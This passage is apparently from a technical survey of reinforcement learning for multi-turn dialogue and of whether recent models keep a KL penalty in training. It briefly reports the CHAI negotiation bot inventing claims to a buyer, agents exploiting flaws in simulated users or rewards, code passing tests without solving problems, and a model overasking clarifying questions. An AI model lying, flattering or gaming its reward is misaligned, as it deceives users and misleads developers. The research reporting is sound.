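*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem with logged conversations, called covariate shift. Developers often train on the last reply of a recorded conversation and treat the earlier turns as fixed context. Another model usually wrote the assistant's earlier replies, but in use the policy has to continue from its own. For example, a policy that has learned to ask what went wrong also needs practice in using the answer, which it can't get from logs in which the assistant always sent a plan immediately.

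### Inference when the user writes part of the text

In their Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, Korbak and colleagues consider a complete text that the model writes alone, with no notion of a changing state. In a conversation, the user writes part of the text.

Applying the formula for the best policy to whole conversations would multiply the probability of each one by exp(reward/β), including the user's share. Suppose only one user in five answers the clarifying question. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 99%, because the conversations with answers end so much better. It then values the question at

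0.1 × ln( 0.2 × e⁹ + 0.8 × e³ ) = 0.74

which beats the general plan. The true average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, which does not.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains this error as an assumption that the agent can partly control its environment. The resulting policy takes large risks for a small chance of a high reward. The problem doesn't arise within a single reply, because adding a token to the text has only one possible result.

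Levine's correction holds the environment's responses at their true probabilities and lets only the policy change. The question is then worth 0.42. The objective is still a form of variational inference, but the policy can approach the posterior only as far as real users' behaviour allows. Finding that policy requires estimates of how users will respond, which the formula for a single output does not provide.

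### Learning values from recorded conversations

Offline methods take those estimates from logged conversations. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to sell second-hand goods, using 6,682 Craigslist advertisements and negotiations that pairs of crowdworkers had held over them. The reward, given at the end of the negotiation, was 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

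At each turn, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the negotiations proposes five replies, and the system draws five prices. A Q-function scores all 25 combinations, and the system chooses one with probability proportional to exp(Q). During training, Q-learning takes its maximum only over replies that the language model proposed. The 2019 DBCQ chatbot applied a similar restriction token by token.

Against five buyer bots, the best version of CHAI made a sale 88.7% of the time and earned 67% of the list price on average, counting failed sales as zero. The language model without the Q-function made a sale 32.9% of the time and earned 21%. The strongest earlier agent, which used hand-designed negotiating moves, made a sale 80.4% of the time and earned 66%, so CHAI sold more often but did not earn significantly more. Sixteen people also negotiated with a simpler version of CHAI and rated it 15.8 out of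 20, compared with 12.8 for the language model alone.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in CHAI's objective rewarded truthfulness. In one conversation, CHAI told a buyer that it had bought a phone new from Apple and used it for only a month, although neither claim was in the advertisement.

Snell and colleagues' method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), estimates values for tokens instead of whole replies. It fits the value of a state to the upper end of the Q-values of tokens that people used, instead of taking a maximum over the vocabulary, which could overrate tokens missing from the data. To do this, it gives more weight to errors where the Q-value is above the estimate. If the Q-values are 0 and 1 equally often, an ordinary average gives 0.5, while weighting the upper errors nine times as heavily gives 0.9.

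ILQL generates text without training a new policy. It multiplies each token's probability under a supervised model by exp(w · (Q − V)), where V is the value of the state and w sets the strength of this adjustment. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with w in place of 1/β.

In the picture-guessing game, the penalty for yes-or-no answers tested whether a method could assign credit across turns, because the model had to avoid questions that would prompt such answers. ILQL scored −5.57, losing about half as many points as imitation. A simpler method scored −5.91 by estimating how well the recorded games had turned out after each token, without looking for better continuations. This suggests that most of the gain came from learning which questions had worked, and little from planning. ILQL's lead over the simpler method grew to about one point when the penalty also covered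 other uninformative answers. Without these penalties, all the methods scored between −5.07 and −5.25 because the recorded questions were already close to the best possible.

### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues extended preference learning from replies to complete conversations. In their main test, a model playing a teacher taught a topic to a model playing a student. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, but the teacher started without this information. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, compared pairs of finished lessons, and a smaller network learned to predict its choices.

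In their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the policy generates two conversations from the same starting point and the preference network compares them. A value model predicts the result from each turn, which helps assign credit to individual turns. MTPO aims to find a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, after allowing for the KL penalty. It therefore does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption that all conversations can be scored on one scale. The researchers also tested multi-turn RLHF, which makes this assumption but otherwise works in the same way.

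The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons to the second's, using the better of two MTPO variants.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

To check whether the single-turn method lost only because its judge was not shown how each lesson would continue, the researchers tried a version in which the judge compared two replies using both conversations played to the end. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of the time, according to a smaller judge. One explanation they offer is that the labels go out of date as training changes the policy, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued.

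These are strong results for conversation-level feedback, but no people took part. Gemini Ultra both supplied the preferences and judged the lessons, so the experiment measures how well each method optimized for that model's judgments.

### Regression on future reward

REFUEL, introduced by Gao, Zhan and colleagues, assigns credit by branching conversations. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two different replies at that turn and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation. Because the conversations are identical before the branch, the difference between their scores is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the difference in value between the two replies.

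Training then minimises

( (1/η) · [ ln( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − ln( π(y′) / π_t(y′) ) ] − [ R − R′ ] )²

where y and y′ are the two replies, R and R′ are the final scores, π_t is the policy that held the conversations and η sets the size of the update. As in DPO, comparing two replies removes the unknown constant Z, and no value model is needed. If the branch with the clarifying question ends at 0.9 and the branch with the general plan at 0.6, the difference is 0.3. With η = 10, the regression aims to raise the log odds of the question by 3.

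The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts. The table shows average win rates for four versions that use the same form of loss, with REFUEL at the bottom right.

| What training compares | Earlier turns from recorded conversations | Earlier turns from the current policy |
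|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the last reply | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Two replies at any turn, each continued to the end | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Both changes helped by similar amounts. Some of these gaps are small for 500 prompts, but the pattern across turns supports the explanation. The win rate of the version at the top left fell from 60.0% at the first turn to 48.4% at the fifth, while REFUEL's rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. REFUEL also beat the 70-billion-parameter model at the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model had a better average, at 61.2%.

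In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, so some of its advantage comes from being trained to continue its own conversations.

### Rewards from simulated future turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put the future directly into the reward for each reply. GPT-4o mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

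score = task success − min( λ · tokens, 1 ) + interactivity

The second term limits how much the user has to read and write. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues used the rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO.

In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. The first reply is complete code, but it also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user did not request. The second asks which tokeniser to use and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, and a test of task success gives both replies zero. Looking two or three turns ahead gives the second reply a much higher reward, because by then it has led to the right function.

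The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and CollabLLM trained with online DPO, which takes new samples from the policy during training.

| | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
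| Interactivity in document writing (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task success improved modestly in absolute terms. Interactivity rose most, but it was part of the reward. A comparison on the document task was a better test of the central idea. Rewarding the same qualities worked better with simulated future turns than without them. Simulating two turns ahead balanced quality and computation well.

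CollabLLM also asked questions when it should not have. On a separate test of conversational questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. By these figures, CollabLLM would choose the right action less often than the original model if fewer than about a third of questions were ambiguous.

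Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted version, which asked many unnecessary questions. About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, against 39% for the original model. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study covered only document writing, so it is unclear whether people would also prefer CollabLLM for coding or mathematics.

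### The KL penalty over many turns

The KL divergence extends easily to conversations. Shani and colleagues prove that the divergence between the conversations of two policies is the sum of the divergences at each of the assistant's turns, averaged over the conversations the first policy would have. The user's messages add nothing to the sum because a user would respond to the same text in the same way whichever policy wrote it.

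The KL penalty, summed over a conversation, can become large compared with a reward that arrives only once. If the reference model asks the clarifying question 5% of the time and the policy always asks it, that turn adds about 3 nats. If each of the next three replies adds 2 nats, the total is about 9, and at β = 0.1 the penalty cancels the entire final score of 0.9. A coefficient tuned on single replies may therefore be too large for whole conversations.

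In MTPO, the value of a reply includes the penalties on all later turns, so the policy learns to account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. In theory, the algorithm also penalises distance from the previous policy. Shani and colleagues left this second penalty out in practice because the penalty against the fixed reference model already kept training stable.

REFUEL instead restrains each update only against the previous policy. With the prepared questions from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, it ended 93 nats from the original model and had a win rate of 79.6%. The version trained only on last replies that followed its own earlier turns ended 63 nats away and won 73.4%. The version trained on last replies in recorded conversations moved furthest, 122 nats, and had the highest reward-model score of the three, but won only 70.4%.

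CHAI and ILQL have no KL penalty on their replies. Both instead limit replies with a supervised language model, which generates the candidates in CHAI and supplies token probabilities in ILQL. CollabLLM uses standard algorithms, and its DPO versions include the reference model in the loss.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all depend on language models that play the user. The best evidence for this approach is CollabLLM's user study, in which a policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the simulated user also worked better with people.

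Other policies have learned habits that suit only their simulated partner. Verma and colleagues warn that an agent can exploit errors in a model of the user, and that its language may degenerate as a result. They tested an older negotiation agent that had been trained against a learned buyer to get high prices. It sold every item at full price to two of five buyer bots, but made a sale to the other three only 0%, 1% and 11% of the time.

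A simulated user can also be too cooperative. If it always answers the question about the driving test, asking appears to be worth 0.9. If only 40% of real users answer, asking is worth 0.54, less than sending the general plan. This might help explain CollabLLM's unnecessary questions, since its simulated user knew the goal and could supply any missing detail, but the study did not test this explanation.

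Much of the work in 2026 has gone into better simulators. Developers often train them on logs with the roles reversed, so the model learns to write the user's messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that such simulators sound natural but are extremely poor at pursuing their assigned goal. It proposes training them further with GRPO, using a reward for both qualities. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that agents performed significantly worse with a simulator trained to write more realistic dialogue. Scores from less realistic simulators may therefore be too high.

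*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator matches people in how they behave and how they rate an assistant. A simulator can fail at one without failing at the other. For example, it might ask realistic questions but give high ratings to answers that would annoy a person.

Researchers are also looking for feedback on individual turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes methods in which a language model judges every turn, one to reduce deception and another to suit different users. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines a reward for the task with the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions. It turns these into coaching notes on particular replies and trains the assistant on the notes. The assistant sees only the public conversation when it talks to the simulator. This method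 assigns credit in more detail than a final score does, but it relies on the simulator's thoughts resembling those of real users.

The choice of final score matters as much as the simulator. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on real user dialogues and used it to test marketing chatbots on both persuasion and reply quality. Better replies did not necessarily bring more sales, so a chatbot trained to maximize sales could behave quite differently from one trained to give good replies.

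## Do current systems still use the KL penalty?

The three assistants of 2022 that learned by reinforcement learning were all trained with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Since 2025, several developers have dropped the penalty when training models to reason, while DeepSeek has kept it and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has measured the distance from a more recent version of the policy. The penalty is still normal in training on human preferences. Lambert calls it the most popular way to restrain the policy and says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

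Whether a system uses the KL penalty largely depends on the type of reward. A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running a program's tests. A preference reward comes from a model that judges quality and can be wrong. Large developers now often use both types.

### What the developers disclose

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made training on verifiable rewards widely known. DeepSeek trained it using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Within two months, two open projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero (StepFun and Tsinghua University) and DAPO (ByteDance and Tsinghua), had trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. Mistral also omitted the penalty when training its reasoning model Magistral, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same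 for Olmo 3. DeepSeek described its later practice in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek V4*.

| Developer and model | Date | Reward | KL term | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | January 2025 | Mostly checked answers, with reward models for general tasks | Kept, with a reference model that changes | Balance exploration and stability |
| StepFun and Tsinghua, Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | Checked answers | Dropped | Better results, less memory, less tuning |
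| ByteDance and Tsinghua, DAPO | March 2025 | Checked answers | Dropped | Reasoning models move far from the start anyway |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | May 2025 | Checked answers and model judgements | Not stated | None |
| Mistral, Magistral | June 2025 | Checked answers | Dropped | The policy diverges anyway, so the extra model is not worth its cost |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Checked answers and the model's own judgements | Measured from the previous policy | Stable learning |
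| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Checked answers and a language model judge | Dropped | Freer updates, with no over-optimisation or instability seen |
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Rules and rubrics | Kept and corrected, at different strengths | Stable training; mathematics can do better with little or none |
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek V4* | April 2026 | Rules and rubrics | Probably kept for specialist models | None |
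| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, current models | 2026 | Not disclosed in detail | Not disclosed | None |

The entry for V4 is an inference. Its developers trained specialist models using GRPO, with settings close to those of their earlier work, and they describe running "teacher and reference models" at reduced precision to save time. This suggests they used a KL term, since a reference model would have little purpose in GRPO without one.

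Qwen3 is harder to classify because its developers used GRPO, which normally includes the penalty, but did not say whether they kept it. When Qwen's researchers published a related algorithm, GSPO, in July 2025, they left the KL term out of the formulas for brevity, so the formulas do not show whether they used it in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published reports on their models' abilities and risks, but these do not give the training objective. The coefficients that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022 do not show what they use now.

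### DeepSeek's corrected penalty

DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning and tool use, and a generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt for general requests. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty varied by subject, and that mathematics sometimes went better with a weak penalty or none. This is the most direct evidence from a large system that the right strength depends on the task.

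The developers also changed how they estimated the penalty. Standard GRPO puts the low-variance estimate in the loss, which pushes a token's probability back up with a strength of u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, u is 500 and the push is 499. Such tokens are rarely sampled, but when one is, it can outweigh everything else in the batch. The developers report that these noisy updates accumulate, make the samples worse and destabilise training.

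Their remedy is to multiply the estimate by π/π_old, as Zhang and colleagues had proposed. For a token that the current policy has just sampled, this reduces the push from 499 to ln 500, or about 6.2. Shah and colleagues note that the correction is correct only for each token taken separately. Correcting for a whole reply would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and that product is very noisy. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of just 1.01 at each, the product is about 21,000.

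Many of the developers who dropped the KL penalty had started from GRPO, so some of the harm they avoided may have come from GRPO's faulty estimate of the KL divergence rather than from the penalty itself. Nobody has repeated their experiments with DeepSeek's corrected estimate.

### Measuring from the latest policy

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 by minimising

( r − r̄ − τ · ln[ π(y) / π_old(y) ] )²

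where r is the reply's reward, r̄ is the average for replies to the same prompt and π_old is the policy that wrote them. The constant τ has the role of β. If a reply scores 1 point above average and τ is 0.5, the loss is zero when the reply has become e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

This resembles the usual penalty, except that the policy is compared with its own version from the previous round, so it can move just as far again in each round. As with reference resets, many such rounds would ideally have the same effect as a much weaker penalty against one fixed reference model. The term therefore controls the speed of training but does not pull the policy back to its starting point.

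*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of moving comparison. Its software records which version of the policy generated each reply and measures the divergence from that version, even if the policy has changed several times since. This is useful in large systems, where one group of machines generates replies while another updates the model.

### The case for dropping it

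A reward model is reliable only when the policy's text is similar to the reward model's training data. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution does not have this limitation, because it ignores the reasoning before the answer. Automated checks can still have loopholes, as when generated code passes its tests without solving the problem, but closing the loophole is a more direct remedy than using a KL penalty to discourage all unfamiliar text.

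An ordinary KL penalty also becomes very large when a model reasons at length. Suppose training shifts each token by an average of 0.05 nats. Over a 24-token continuation like those of Ziegler and colleagues, that adds up to 1.2 nats. Over a 10,000-token solution it adds up to 500 nats, and at InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 the penalty would be 10 points, while the reward for a correct answer is only 1. DAPO argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the original, whereas a model that learns to reason at length may have to change a great deal.

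The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems without the KL penalty. It scored 50% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with twice as many steps. This shows that a strong reasoning model does not need the penalty. It does not show that removing the penalty helped, because the developers did not test that change separately. They tested five other changes one after another, which together raised the score from 30% to 50%.

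Open-Reasoner-Zero compared PPO with a KL term in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. Training was most stable and the results were best with neither. Dropping the penalty also removed the need to tune β. The project's 32-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen2.5, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after a tenth of the training steps that DeepSeek's model took.

The last argument against the penalty is that it takes too many computing resources. Mistral found that Magistral's policy moved a long way even with a penalty, and concluded that running a second model to measure the distance was not worthwhile. For the largest models, the second model needs a lot of memory. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a frozen copy of it would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. But DeepSeek's work on V4 shows that developers can manage such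 demands if they think it worthwhile. In the last stage of training, V4 learned from more than ten other models, whose weights the software kept in shared storage and loaded as needed.

### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

A developer can also weaken the penalty for some tokens and keep it for the rest. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) tested this on addition with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The model first learned by imitation to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. It then trained on slightly longer numbers with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

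The model's mistakes were concentrated in a few places, which the researchers call critical tokens. When it reached the extra digit, it tended to continue as if the number were shorter, and it never recovered from this error. The original model was noticeably less certain about critical tokens than about the rest of its output. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in certainty was 0.33 for a model trained on numbers of up to three digits and 0.13 for one trained on up to seven.

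Their method multiplies each token's penalty by the original model's certainty, raised to a chosen power:

weight = [ (H_max − H) / H_max ]^k

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction and H_max is the highest possible entropy. If the model is completely certain, the weight is 1. With k = 10, a certainty of 0.87 reduces the weight to about 0.25, so the policy receives a quarter of the usual penalty for changing that choice.

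Vassoyan and colleagues compared the two penalties on a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and now had to add eight-digit numbers. The weighted penalty gave significantly higher accuracy. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but often fell back to where it had started with the standard one. The advantage held for a wide range of k.

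The paper's title overstates the result, since the penalty stays at nearly full strength for most tokens. The method also relies on the original model being unsure where it is wrong. If the model is confident in a mistake, the weight stays close to 1 and the penalty makes the mistake harder to correct. A dialogue model may well be confident in a bad habit, such as flattering the user. The researchers acknowledge the overconfidence problem and the narrowness of their test.

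### The case for keeping it

The argument for a penalty is strongest where the reward comes from a learned model. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) trains translation models on scores from two quality estimators, with a KL penalty against the fine-tuned starting model. The estimators can give a high score to a fluent translation in the wrong language, so the reward also depends on a program that identifies the language. This check blocks a known exploit, while the penalty discourages large changes to the model, including ones that lead to unknown exploits.

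Some recent work manages without a penalty even here. Olmo 3's developers trained without one, using a language model to judge ordinary chat, and saw no over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues, whose method has no explicit penalty and outperformed GRPO, argue that staying near the reference model suppresses useful changes along with harmful ones. They still measured the KL divergence and used it to decide how much error in the reward to allow for.

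Finding the right strength can also take trial and error. *In-Context VLA* (2026) reports that a model that controls robots was about equally accurate for any β from 0.005 to 0.02. With a smaller β, the policy drifted from its well-trained starting point and became unstable, and with a larger one it could not learn to time its tool use better. Controlling robots differs from conversation, but the result shows that a penalty can help even when the policy has a definite task to complete.

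Another reason to keep a model close to the original is to preserve its skills. The main evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal), which found a close relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The researchers measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, yet it predicted how much the model lost on old tasks. A developer could therefore watch for forgetting without testing every earlier skill. The correlation was very strong in a small network that classified images, but weaker in language models.

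In the same small setting, the researchers worked out which correct answers would move the network least from its original state, then trained it to imitate those answers. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so how far the network moves seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, they measured that movement with forward KL, while the usual penalty is reverse KL.

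A KL penalty also helps to preserve variety, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps equally good replies in the same proportions as the reference model. Without the penalty, any mixture of two correct methods earns the maximum reward, so if chance favours one method during sampling, nothing in the objective restores the other. This matters little when users need only the answer, but more in conversation, where people may want different kinds of help with the same problem.

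### What restrains a policy without the penalty?

Other training settings can still limit how far the policy moves when the KL term is removed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero in several GRPO runs but uses clipping, a low learning rate or both. In two of these runs, a token's probability can fall by 20% or rise by 28% per batch before clipping takes effect. DAPO introduced these uneven limits to keep the output varied, since a higher upper limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further.

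Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each batch but not over a whole training run, which may have thousands of batches. DeepSeek added another short-range limit to V3.2. It leaves a poor reply out of the update if the policy has already moved too far from the version that wrote it, but keeps good replies however far the policy has moved.

The learning rate more directly limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. The runs in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* used a rate of one millionth, so a thousand steps could move a parameter by about 0.001, and usually by much less because many of the changes cancel out. Stopping training early also limits this distance, and Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty itself worked much like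 early stopping. To decide when to stop, developers using verifiable rewards can measure the policy's true accuracy on unused problems, which a learned reward does not measure.

On-policy sampling may be the most important of these substitutes, because the algorithm can reinforce only replies the policy already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards any text. *RL's Razor* compared on-policy with recorded data, and training with and without updates that make wrong answers less likely. According to Lambert, the choice of data explained the whole difference, and the updates against wrong answers had no discernible effect.

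Lambert also describes a navigation test by Chu and colleagues (2025), in which models trained with compass directions and then had to use relative ones such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. However, on-policy sampling offers less protection against a faulty reward. Every over-optimised policy trained by PPO or GRPO also learned from its own samples, and it learned to exploit the reward in small steps.

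Developers have also replaced parts of the penalty with measures that each target a problem they already know about. DeepSeek-V3.2's reward for reasoning penalizes length and adds a bonus for keeping to one language. Moonshot AI added an imitation term to Kimi K2's training, using hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting, much as OpenAI had mixed ordinary text into InstructGPT's training. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that apply several alternative rubrics, so that the policy cannot exploit the weaknesses of just one.

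A reference model may also have shaped the policy before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, for example, first went through DPO, whose loss compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. It is therefore accurate to say that Olmo 3 was trained without a KL penalty only for the final stage. Because DPO can lower the probability of both replies in a pair, some developers add an imitation term to keep the preferred reply likely.

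### From a penalty to a target

The KL coefficient has no settled value in research papers from 2026. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses 0.001, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains without labelled answers, uses 0.005. Some of these penalties may have little effect. In standard GRPO with β at 0.001, if a token has become twice as likely as under the reference model, the penalty pushes it back with a strength of 0.0005. If the reply containing that token scores one standard deviation above its group's average, the reward pushes the token's probability up with a strength of 1. The penalty can still add up over a long run, because it always pulls towards the reference model while the pushes from rewards partly cancel across replies. Even so, a policy trained with a reported KL term may be almost unrestrained.

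KL divergence now plays a larger role in the newest Chinese models. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for V4 in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Then, instead of V3.2's mixed training stage, it used on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates replies and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the specialists. DeepSeek computes each divergence over the entire vocabulary at every token, because estimates based only on the sampled token are noisy.

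This is closely related to the original objective, which draws the model towards the best policy under the penalty. Distillation instead draws the model towards a specialist that has already learned from the reward, so the penalty is for differing from the specialist rather than from the model's starting point. If the specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the model will copy the exploit, so any protection has to come from the specialist's own training.

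Moonshot AI took a similar route with *Kimi K3*, training nine specialists by reinforcement learning and then combining them into one model through on-policy distillation, according to research notes on the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports using reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, with no new algorithm. Its developers attribute essentially all of the improvement to better training tasks and data, which suggests the exact form of the KL term now matters less than the quality of the reward.

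The penalty against a fixed starting model is still used mainly with learned rewards, where the policy's errors and the reward model's errors can reinforce each other. With verifiable rewards it has become optional, and the evidence from mathematics favours a weak penalty or none. Some systems without this penalty still restrain the policy through clipping, low learning rates or moving reference points. These methods slow the policy's changes but, unlike the original penalty, don't keep pulling it back toward the starting model.
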